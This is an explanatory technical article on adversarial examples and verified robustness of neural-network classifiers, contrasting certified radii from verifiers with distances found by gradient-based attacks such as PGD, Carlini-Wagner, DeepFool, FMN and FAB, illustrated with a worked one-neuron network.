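# Adversarial examples on the boundary of a verified robustness region: finding the nearest misclassified input, and why search can miss it

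## What the nearest misclassified input is, and what a verified radius says about it

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model misclassifies even though it lies close to one the model classifies correctly. In the usual example, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier's label switches from right to wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on the subject, treats finding the closest such image as an optimisation problem, in which the change must be as small as possible while still making the model return a chosen wrong label. Because exact computation is hard in general, the paper gives an approximate method instead.

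Researchers use attacks and verifiers to bound the distance to the nearest misclassified input. An attack is a search procedure, usually guided by gradients, that looks for adversarial examples. When it finds one, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on it. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no error, because the search may have missed one. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a whole region around the input contains no errors. The distance to the nearest misclassified input therefore lies between the radius the verifier proves and the distance to the closest adversarial example the attack finds.

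### Inputs, distances and margins

A classifier takes a list of numbers x as input, computes one score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. For a greyscale image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, x has 784 entries, one per pixel, each between 0 and 1.

Whether two inputs are close depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. The l∞ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, and the l2 norm is Euclidean distance. The ball of radius ε around x contains all inputs within distance ε of x. Under l∞ the ball is a box, so a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel move independently by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The choice of norm is a modelling decision. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the norm ball as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". For example,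 a slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but can lie far outside any small l∞ ball.

The margin g(x′) is the correct class's score at x′ minus the highest score among the other classes. The model classifies x′ correctly when g(x′) is positive and misclassifies it otherwise, so a tie counts as an error. Some authors count ties as correct, which does not change any distance calculated below.

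### Three distances

Fix an input x that the model classifies correctly. The true distance r\* is the distance from x to the nearest misclassified input:

r\* = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : g(x′) ≤ 0 }

The infimum ("inf") of a set is the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. The found distance d is the distance to the nearest misclassified input that an attack has produced. A certified radius r_c is one for which a verifier has proved that g stays positive on the whole ball of that radius.

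These three numbers always satisfy r_c ≤ r\* ≤ d. The attack produced a misclassified input, so its distance d belongs to the set above, and the infimum r\* cannot exceed any member of that set. If the proof is sound, every misclassified input lies farther away than r_c, so r_c is a lower bound for the set and cannot exceed r\*, the greatest lower bound.

The right-hand inequality holds however poor the attack's search is, because, as Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, any adversarial example gives a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance. The left-hand inequality is just as easy to satisfy, since r_c = 0 satisfies it for every network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, therefore ask for a certified, non-trivial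 lower bound that is reasonably close to the true value and can be computed in reasonable time, which is much harder to achieve.

We call d − r\* the search gap and r\* − r_c the certificate gap. Running one attack and one verifier gives only the sum of the two gaps, d − r_c. A large sum might come from a weak attack, a weak proof or both, and we can't tell from the sum alone how much each contributes.

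All of this assumes that the model classifies x correctly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that receives a *different class*. If the model is already wrong at x, perhaps because an attacker has altered x, a verifier can still issue a certificate, and the nearest input with a different class may be one the model classifies correctly. Their limiting case is a classifier that returns the same class everywhere, which receives a certificate at every point but is useless. The problem does not arise here, because the margin is defined through the correct class, but it does arise for a deployed system without access to the correct class.

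### A network with one neuron

Most of what can go wrong between r_c and d already goes wrong in a network small enough to work out by hand. Let the input be a single number, let the original input be x = 0, and let the margin be

g(x) = 1 − x − 8·ReLU(−x − 0.4)

where ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of neural networks: it returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the original input, ReLU(−0.4) = 0 and g(0) = 1, so the model is correct there.

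The neuron switches on when −x − 0.4 is positive, that is, to the left of −0.4. To the right of that point g(x) = 1 − x, which reaches zero at x = 1. To the left of it,

g(x) = 1 − x − 8(−x − 0.4) = 1 − x + 8x + 3.2 = 4.2 + 7x

which reaches zero at x = −0.6. The misclassified inputs are therefore everything from 1 upward and everything from −0.6 downward. The nearest one is −0.6, and r\* = 0.6.

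Suppose an attack starts at x = 0 and moves in the direction that decreases g. The slope there is −1, so the attack moves right until it reaches the error at x = 1 and returns d = 1. The nearer error is to the left, at x = −0.6. In that direction, the margin first rises from 1 to 1.4 at x = −0.4, then drops to zero at slope 7. The neuron is off at the starting point and contributes nothing to the slope there, so the local slope gives no indication of the drop. The search gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

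We can compute the certificate with interval arithmetic, the simplest method available, which tracks the lowest and highest value each part of the calculation can take. Here x ranges over [−ε, ε], with ε above 0.4.

- The term 1 − x is at least 1 − ε.
- The neuron's input −x − 0.4 is at most ε − 0.4, so its output is at most ε − 0.4, and 8 times the output is at most 8ε − 3.2.
- Subtracting the highest value of the second part from the lowest value of the first gives g(x) ≥ 1 − ε − (8ε − 3.2) = 4.2 − 9ε.

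This bound is positive when ε is below 4.2/9, so r_c is about 0.467 (strictly, the proof works for every radius below that value). For ε up to 0.4, the neuron stays off and the bound is 1 − ε, which is also positive. The certificate gap is about 0.133, and the whole bracket runs from 0.467 to 1.

The proof stops at 0.467, although the ball contains no misclassified input up to a radius of 0.6, because interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of 1 − x, which occurs at x = ε, with the highest output of the neuron, which occurs at x = −ε. No single input can produce both. This is called the dependency problem. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates it with the expression x − x for x between 0 and 1, which always equals 0, but interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1. In a small network worked through in *Formal Security Analysis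 of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), the computed upper limit of 22 would need one hidden neuron to output 27 while its neighbour outputs 5, and no input achieves both. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

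A better verifier keeps track of the dependence on x. Weng and colleagues do this by trapping each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Here l = −ε − 0.4 and u = ε − 0.4, so ReLU(−x − 0.4) ≤ (ε − 0.4)(ε − x)/(2ε), and

g(x) ≥ 1 − x − 4(ε − 0.4)(ε − x)/ε

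The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its lowest value over the ball is at one of the ends, where it equals 1 − ε on the right and 4.2 − 7ε on the left. Both are positive for every ε below 0.6. The linear bound leaves no certificate gap on this network because there is only one neuron. On small networks where an exact solver could compute the true distance, Weng and colleagues found that their bounds were smaller than that distance by a factor of two to three.

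Bounding the slope of g can certify a smaller radius than interval arithmetic does. If the slope never exceeds L in size, then g at distance ε is at least g(0) − Lε, so every radius below g(0)/L is safe. The steepest slope anywhere in the example is 7, which certifies a radius of 1/7, about 0.143. Within the ball of radius 0.4, the slope has size 1 throughout, and using that local bound certifies the whole ball. The same network at the same input therefore has certified radii of 0.143, 0.4, 0.467 and 0.6, all correct, because a certified radius depends on the proof method as well as the network. For this network, r_c means the interval bound's 0.467 unless stated otherwise.

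Estimates without a proof belong in neither column. The CLEVER score, for instance, estimates the steepest slope from points sampled around the input. Siedel and colleagues use it as their lower figure but warn that it carries no guarantee. In the example, if every sampled point fell to the right of −0.4, the steepest slope found would have size 1 and the estimated safe radius would be 1, well past the error at −0.6.

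### Which ball has an error on its edge

Suppose g is continuous, as it is for ordinary neural networks, and that some misclassified input exists. Then the nearest one sits at distance exactly r\*, on the edge of the largest ball whose interior is free of errors. Its margin is exactly zero. If the margin there were negative, one could step a little way back toward x, the margin would still be negative, and one would have found a nearer error, which contradicts the choice of the nearest. (This is why Cullen and colleagues require a certified radius to be *strictly* less than r\*: a ball that includes its own edge fails at r\* itself.)

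None of this applies to a ball that a verifier has only certified. In the example, the edge of the certified ball consists of the two points −0.467 and 0.467, where the margins are about 0.933 and 0.533. The model is correct at both points, and the nearest error is 0.133 beyond the edge. The certified ball ends where it does because the verifier's calculation could not prove correctness any farther out. The verified region ends where the errors begin only when the certificate gap is zero.

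At the nearest misclassified input, two classes tie, so rounding can decide whether a program reports an error. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers of this annual contest between verifiers now handle this. They run every submitted counterexample, meaning an input that refutes the property a tool had to prove, through one fixed reference program. The input must lie inside the stated region, with no tolerance. If the reference outputs show an error only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise a rival that claims a proof. Earlier editions allowed tolerance on the constraints themselves, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct.

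The claim about the edge also requires inputs that vary continuously. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) notes that in a discrete and sparse input space, the maximal safe distance can fall short of the minimal distance to failure because there may be no inputs in between. Stored images are also discrete, with pixel values in steps of 1/255, so the nearest misclassified image that a file can store may lie slightly beyond r\*.

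### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Interval arithmetic could not certify the ball of radius 0.5 in the example, although the ball contains no misclassified inputs. A verifier that can fail in this way is called incomplete. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes incomplete from complete verifiers by the set of outputs they use. The outputs that a network can produce from inputs in the ball usually form a set with a complicated shape, and an incomplete verifier replaces it with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set includes no wrong answer, neither does the true set, and the ball is certified. If the larger set does include a wrong answer, the network may be unable to produce that answer from any input in the ball, so the question stays open. A complete verifier uses the exact set and, given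 enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample.

Exact verification can take too long. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is sure to finish in time polynomial in the network's size. Approximating the distance is also hard in general. For the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons. For scale, ln 10,000 is about 9.2. This worst-case result is weak evidence about typical networks, but it rules out a fast verifier that guarantees a small certificate gap on every network.

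In practice, people combine methods by taking the largest radius that any verifier certifies, since one valid proof is enough, and the smallest distance that any attack finds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. The slower of two incomplete verifiers certified 22% when it ran alone, partly because it failed to converge on some inputs. Running the faster verifier first and the slower one on the remaining inputs certified 36%, in less than half the time the slower one took alone.

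Complete verifiers have become far faster, but they still run out of time on some questions. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 unanswered, including 14.33% of the questions about one network. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one under a time limit.

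Inputs that the verifier leaves undecided can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly everywhere in the ball. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with an l∞ radius of 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of inputs for one network and left 6.58% undecided, so that network's robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust even though the verifier certified fewer of its inputs.

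### From "is there an error?" to "how near is it?"

The last few paragraphs were about whether there is an error within a fixed radius ε, which is what benchmarks usually test. This test discards information. Siedel and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that both score 0%, although one is robust on every test input up to just below ε and the other is not robust at all. Measuring the distance to the nearest error would distinguish them.

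However, asking the fixed-radius question at several radii does yield the distance. If a ball contains an error, so does every larger ball around the same input, so the true answer changes from no to yes only once, at r\*, and bisection can find that change. In the example, the search starts with the bracket from 0 to 1, because the attack has already found an error at distance 1, and runs a complete verifier at the midpoint of each bracket. The verifier returns a proof at 0.5, so r\* is above 0.5. It then returns counterexamples at 0.75 and 0.625, followed by proofs at 0.5625 and 0.59375. These five queries narrow the bracket to 0.59375–0.625, and each further query halves it. Ten queries in total bring its width below 0.001, the precision that Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* when they ran this procedure on a small MNIST network.

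The same loop can use an incomplete verifier or an attack, but it then converges on a different value. The table gives the numbers for the one-neuron network.

| Radius ε | True lowest margin in the ball | Interval lower bound | Lowest margin that descent from 0 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.40 |
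| 0.70 | −0.70 | −2.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | −2.80 | −4.80 | 0.00 |

Bisection on the interval bound converges to 0.467, where that bound changes sign, while bisection on the attack converges to 1. Between those radii, the verifier cannot prove safety and the attack cannot find an error. Only the true margin shows that the answer changes at 0.6. An incomplete verifier's failure to find a proof therefore gives no upper bound on r\*, and a failed attack gives no lower bound.

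With that restriction, the procedure is standard. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts with an upper end of 0.01, raises it for as long as verification succeeds, then bisects a fixed number of times and returns the lower end, which is the largest radius verified. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used bisection to find both a lower bound, with linear programming, and an upper bound, with projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used fixed-radius attack. On ten MNIST images, the certified distances were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained to be certifiable.

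GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis introduced in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), grows the ball directly instead of relying on yes-or-no questions. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is a linear function within each one. GeoCert keeps a list of the walls of the regions it has explored, sorted by distance from x, and repeatedly takes the nearest. If that wall leads into another region, the algorithm adds the new region's walls to the list. If the wall is part of the boundary between classes, the algorithm stops, and the distance to it is r\*. In the one-neuron network, the starting region has a wall at −0.4, where the neuron switches on, and a class boundary at 1. GeoCert takes the wall at distance 0.4 first, finds a class boundary at −0.6 behind it, and takes that next because 0.6 is less than 1. Its lower bound on r\* rises from 0.4 to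 0.6, which is the exact value. Stopping after the first step would still give a valid certified radius of 0.4.

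## How gradient search looks for the nearest misclassified input

Exact methods such as GeoCert become too slow on large networks, so researchers usually look for a nearby error by following the gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes as each pixel changes. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The problem to solve is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

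where δ is the change to the original input x. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, explain why this is harder than searching a ball of fixed radius. A program can move any point back into a ball by shrinking the change. No comparably simple operation moves a point into the set of misclassified inputs, because the shape of that set depends on the whole network. The attacks below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

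### Searching a ball of fixed radius

PGD starts at x, or at a random point in the ball around it, and repeats one update. Under the l∞ norm the update is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − α·sign(∇g(x_t)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the step size α in whichever direction lowers the margin. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the nearest allowed value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same update to increase a loss instead of decreasing a margin. A single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, an older attack.

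PGD returns a point in the ball, and the attack has succeeded if the margin there is zero or negative. The point often lies at the edge of the ball even when there are misclassified inputs closer to x, because the update does not favour points near x. Estimating the distance to the nearest misclassified input therefore requires running PGD at several radii and keeping the smallest radius at which it succeeds. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) used this search over radii for both the one-step attack and an iterated version.

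Bisection over ε needs fewer runs, but if PGD misses an error at one radius, every later run uses a larger radius. Starting PGD from many points at each radius makes a miss less likely but takes more computation. With ten radii, 20 starts per radius and 40 steps per start, one image requires 8,000 gradient computations.

The choice of loss matters as much as the number of starts. PGD commonly uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves its labels unchanged but shrinks the cross-entropy gradient towards zero at correctly classified inputs. Once the gradient rounds to zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the network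 looks robust. The margin avoids this problem because its gradient grows with the scores.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, although the final points were far apart. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but said their experiments could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. The error at −0.6 in the one-neuron network is a similar point, which PGD from x = 0 misses.

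### Trading distance against misclassification

The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the constraint on the margin with a penalty. In its l2 form, when any wrong class will do, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c·max( g(x + δ), 0 )

The first term keeps the change small. The second penalises a correct classification and becomes zero once the model is wrong. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If c is too small, the search stops before it reaches a misclassified input. If c is too large, distance has little effect on the search, which moves towards whichever misclassified input is easiest to reach.

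In the one-neuron network, gradient descent from 0 moves right, where the objective is δ² + c(1 − δ), which is lowest at δ = c/2. With c = 1, the descent stops at 0.5, where the model is still correct. It first reaches the error at 1 when c = 2, so the attack returns d = 1. For every c above 0.4, the objective's lowest value anywhere is 0.36, at the closer error δ = −0.6. Descent from 0 never reaches that error, whatever the value of c, because the objective rises at first on the left.

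Since the right c differs between images, the attack runs a binary search for the smallest value of c that still produces a misclassification. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best over all values of c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. Both distances come from the same gradient search, so the comparison gives no information about r\*. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

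The 2016 paper also compared seven ways to write the misclassification term and reported a threefold difference in distance between the best and the worst. Terms based on the model's probabilities did badly when the model was very confident at the original image. For one of them, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a constant c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large near a misclassified input. The margin, which is the difference between raw scores, changes at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

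The limit on pixel values can also stall the attack. If the program clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1 only when it evaluates the objective, a pixel that has gone far past the limit has zero gradient and may never return. The attack avoids this by writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies in the allowed range for every w, and searching over w.

The l∞ norm depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, a gradient step on the norm reduces the first change and leaves the second free to grow. At the next step the roles reverse, and the search can oscillate this way indefinitely. The l∞ version of the search therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ, and multiplies τ by 0.9 whenever all the changes are below it.

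The attack can also start from several random points drawn from the ball whose radius is the best distance found so far. For the one-neuron network, that ball runs from −1 to 1, and 30% of it lies to the left of −0.4, where the slope leads to the nearer error.

### DeepFool's straight-line approximation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case with an exact answer. If the margin were a linear function, the errors would begin at a flat surface, and the shortest way there would be straight along the gradient. DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point x_i, takes the step that would be exact if this were true, and repeats:

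x_{i+1} = x_i − g(x_i)·∇g(x_i) / ‖∇g(x_i)‖²

The step has length g(x_i)/‖∇g(x_i)‖, the margin divided by its slope. With more than two classes, DeepFool computes this length for each wrong class and steps towards the class with the shortest one. It stops as soon as the label changes. Because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, the attack multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end.

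On the one-neuron network g(0) = 1 and the slope is −1, so

x₁ = 0 − 1·(−1)/1² = 1

DeepFool approximates the margin at 0 by the line 1 − x, whose only zero is at 1. It steps to 1 and stops because the margin there is zero. It returns d = 1, or 1.02 with the final multiplication, and misses the nearer zero at −0.6 because the line has no zero on the left. From −0.5, the same formula gives the right answer in one step. The margin there is 0.7 and the slope is 7, so the step is −0.1 and lands exactly on −0.6.

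DeepFool has no step size or penalty constant to choose, and it usually needs only a few steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it is greedy and might not converge to the smallest change. Croce and Hein identify a cause that appears only when the input has more than one dimension. After the first step, DeepFool moves toward the part of the boundary nearest to its *current* point, which may not be the part nearest to x. No later step corrects for this, so it typically ends up farther from x than necessary.

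### Changing the radius during the search

PGD needs a fresh run for every radius, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs one for every c. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the l2 attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, adjusts the radius within a single run. At each iteration it does the following:

1. Take a step of fixed length α along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the current point is misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
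3. Rescale the change so that its length is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to their allowed range.

DDN returns the closest misclassified point it has visited. It grows or shrinks the search radius ε based only on the model's predicted label, so there is no weight to tune between distance and misclassification. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took under 10 minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours.

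The one-neuron network shows how the attack behaves near the boundary. Suppose γ = 0.05 and the starting radius is 1. The original input is classified correctly, so the radius grows and the first point is 1.05, which is misclassified. The next is 0.9975, which is correct, then 1.0474, then 0.9950. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the misclassified points approach the boundary in steps of a quarter of a percent. After 39 iterations the attack has found a misclassified point at about 1.001. With more dimensions, the same thing happens wherever the sphere of radius ε just touches the boundary. The gradient there points along the existing change to the input, so further steps adjust the length of that change but not its direction.

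Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to the l0, l1 and l∞ norms, where l0 counts the changed inputs. Their attack, FMN, uses the margin as its loss and has three rules for the radius:

- Before it has found any error, it sets ε = ‖δ‖ + g(x + δ)/‖∇g(x + δ)‖_q, the current distance plus an estimate of how far the boundary still is. The q denotes the dual norm, which measures slopes in the way that matches the norm chosen for distances (for l∞ it is l1).
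- If the current point is misclassified, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and never lets it exceed the best distance so far.
- If it has found an error before but the current point is correct, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.

Both γ and the step size shrink over the run, which damps the oscillation. DDN always rescales the change to length ε, whereas FMN projects it into the ball of radius ε only if it lies outside. Pintor and colleagues found that rescaling at every step hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels.

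FMN converges to a point on the boundary where the gradient of the margin and the gradient of the distance point in opposite directions. At such a point, no small move along the boundary immediately reduces the distance. The nearest misclassified input meets this condition, but so do many others. On the one-neuron network, the first rule gives ε = 0 + 1/1 = 1, the same estimate as DeepFool's, and FMN settles at 1.

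Later versions change how FMN moves inside the ball. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) tunes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for each model but keeps FMN's rules for the radius. *HO-FMN* (2024) starts with an infinite radius, so the constraint doesn't limit the first steps.

### Staying near the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the surface where the model's label changes. Croce and Hein designed their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to correct DeepFool's drift. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary with a flat surface at each step. It then finds two points on that surface, the one nearest to the current point x_i and the one nearest to the original input x. Writing P for the projection onto the surface, the basic step is

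x_{i+1} = (1 − a)·P(x_i) + a·P(x)

The weight a is the distance from x_i to the surface divided by the sum of the two distances, up to a fixed maximum. When x_i is close to the boundary, a is small and the attack stays near x_i, where the flat approximation is accurate. The P(x) term pulls the search towards the original input, which DeepFool does not do. FAB also steps slightly past the surface to cross the boundary sooner.

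Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB records its distance from x and moves 10% of the way back. Repeating this lets the attack follow the boundary towards x. FAB has no step size to choose, and multiplying all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change the result.

A restart of FAB begins at a random point whose distance from x is half the best distance so far. On the one-neuron network, the first run finds the error at 1, so a restart begins near 0.5 or −0.5. From −0.5, the flat approximation gives −0.6 immediately, as it did for DeepFool, so half of all restarts find the nearest error. They would all miss it if the left-hand slope began at −0.55 instead of −0.4, because both restart points would then lead to 1.

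*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts at a misclassified point far from x, such as an image of another class, and follows the boundary towards x. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem to find the best direction along the boundary, subject to the pixel limits and a trust region, which is a maximum step length within which it relies on the local approximation. The size of the trust region is the only setting. Gradients are likely to be informative near the boundary, so the attack is less likely to be stopped by the vanishing gradients that can stop PGD at the original input. Pintor and colleagues note that each step takes a relatively large amount of computation and that the attack needs a misclassified point to start from.

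*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the idea of walking along the boundary with its Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The attack tries random moves, rejects the unsuitable ones and adjusts its step size as it goes, so it needs only the model's final label.

The starting point of this type of attack determines which part of the boundary it explores. The boundary of the one-neuron network is two separate points, −0.6 and 1. Starting from 2, the attack reaches the boundary at 1 and can't move along it to the other point. Starting from −2, it reaches −0.6. In an image classifier, the boundary is a surface that the attack can move along, but it can still stop at a point that is closer to x than the boundary points around it and farther from x than a misclassified input elsewhere.

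### Bisecting the line back to the original input

Several of these attacks return a point slightly beyond the boundary, because they step past it on purpose or take steps of finite length. Removing this overshoot takes little compute. If the original input is x and the attack returns x + δ, every point on the line between them has the form x + tδ, with t between 0 and 1, and lies at distance t‖δ‖ from x. The model is right at t = 0 and wrong at t = 1, so if the margin is continuous, the line crosses the boundary somewhere in between. Bisection on t locates a crossing to within a thousandth of the line's length in ten runs of the model, without gradients.

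FAB uses only three runs because it takes into account the sizes of the margins as well as their signs. It draws a straight line between the margins at the two ends and tests the point where that line reaches zero. Suppose an attack on the one-neuron network returned 1.05. The margins are 1 at the original input and −0.05 at 1.05, so the first guess is 1.05 × 1/(1 + 0.05) = 1, which is exact because the margin is linear between those two inputs.

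Bisection can't return −0.6, however long it runs, because every point it tests is the original input plus a positive multiple of the same δ, and the nearer error lies in the opposite direction. It minimises only over the multiple t, whereas finding r\* requires minimising over directions as well. In higher dimensions, bisection also overestimates r\* when the direction is only partly wrong. Suppose the boundary near x is flat and the attack's direction is at an angle θ to the shortest route. Under the l2 norm, the line then crosses the boundary at distance r\*/cos θ. Even if bisection finds this crossing exactly, the distance is about 15% too large at 30 degrees and twice r\* at 60 degrees.

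Bisection can even miss a nearer error on the line itself. If the model is wrong for t between 0.3 and 0.4 and again from 0.8 onwards, it classifies the midpoint, 0.5, correctly, so bisection discards the lower half and converges to 0.8.

### Searching one linear region at a time

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) replace small gradient steps with exact solutions within the linear regions of a ReLU network, the same regions that GeoCert explores. Inside one region, finding the nearest input that the model assigns to a given wrong class is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum for that region. The problem is a linear program for l∞ and l1, and a quadratic program for l2. Solving it for every wrong class in every region and keeping the smallest distance would give r\*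 exactly, but there are far too many regions to do this.

The attack samples them instead. It begins with a known error and then repeats these steps, 400 or 500 times in the experiments:

1. Pick a random point near the closest error so far, more often on the side facing x.
2. Record which neurons are on and which are off at that point. This identifies its region, and the attack skips regions it has already checked.
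3. Solve the convex problem in that region, and keep the answer if it is closer than the best so far.

The solver also computes a lower bound on the distance achievable in the region, and this bound rises as the solver runs. The attack abandons the region as soon as the bound exceeds the shortest distance found so far. The earlier version of the attack could handle networks with up to 10,000 neurons, and the faster solver made it usable on networks with more than 2.5 million.

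Sampling near the current best point makes sense because the decision boundary continues from one region into the next, but it also keeps the search local. Croce and colleagues draw each new point no farther from the current best error than that error is from x. On the one-neuron network with a best error at 1, all the samples fall between 0 and 2. These lie in the region to the right of −0.4, where the exact solution is 1, so the search never samples the region containing −0.6. To reduce this risk, the attack uses several starting points, which it finds by taking the nearest training image from each of several other classes and bisecting the line from that image to x.

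### Which attacks lead in 2025 and 2026

DDN is still among the strongest attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, in which DDN, σ-zero, PDPGD and APGD consistently performed best. σ-zero is specific to the l0 norm. PDPGD belongs to the same family as the Carlini-Wagner attack, but adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs instead of restarting for each value of c. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and works at a fixed radius.

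In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGDmin, by giving it an adjustable radius much like FMN's. At regular checkpoints, APGDmin can also halve its step size and restart from the best error so far. The researchers then used a greedy procedure to divide 12,000 forward and backward passes per image among a pool of seven attacks. Under l∞, APGDmin received 7,500 passes, PDPGD 3,500 and FMN 1,000. Under l2, about half went to PDGD, a close relative of PDPGD, and the rest to APGDmin and ALMA, another attack that adjusts its penalty as it runs. Most passes went to σ-zero under l0 and to APGDmin under l1.

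DDN was in the pool but received nothing under l2. This is consistent with its high rank in 2025, because the procedure gives an attack credit for finding closer errors than the others have already found, and a strong attack that succeeds on the same images adds little. The pool did not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool, FAB, Brendel-Bethge or the linear-region search, so the 2026 result doesn't show how they would compare. The two groups also share members with the teams behind FMN and σ-zero, and Scionis and colleagues were testing an attack of their own.

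Under both l2 and l∞, the procedure used less than 30% of the passes to run each chosen attack once in its basic form. It used the rest to repeat the same attacks from random starting points or aim them at particular wrong classes.

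## How an exact solver finds the nearest misclassified input and proves it is nearest

Restarting an attack often finds a closer misclassified input, but no number of restarts proves that the distance has reached r\*. An exact solver returns a misclassified input and a proof that no other is closer, or that none is closer by more than a stated tolerance. Researchers can get this result by running a complete verifier on balls of different sizes, or by writing the minimisation as a single optimisation problem.

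### Bisection with a complete verifier

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a complete verifier that represents a network as linear equations plus one ReLU constraint per neuron. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle the ReLU constraints.

They bisected over the radius, as in the earlier one-neuron example, starting from the distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack had found. The upper limit δ_max is the distance to the closest misclassified input found so far, so a counterexample can lower it below the midpoint. On the one-neuron network, for instance, a query at 0.75 might return the input −0.7, which lowers δ_max to 0.7.

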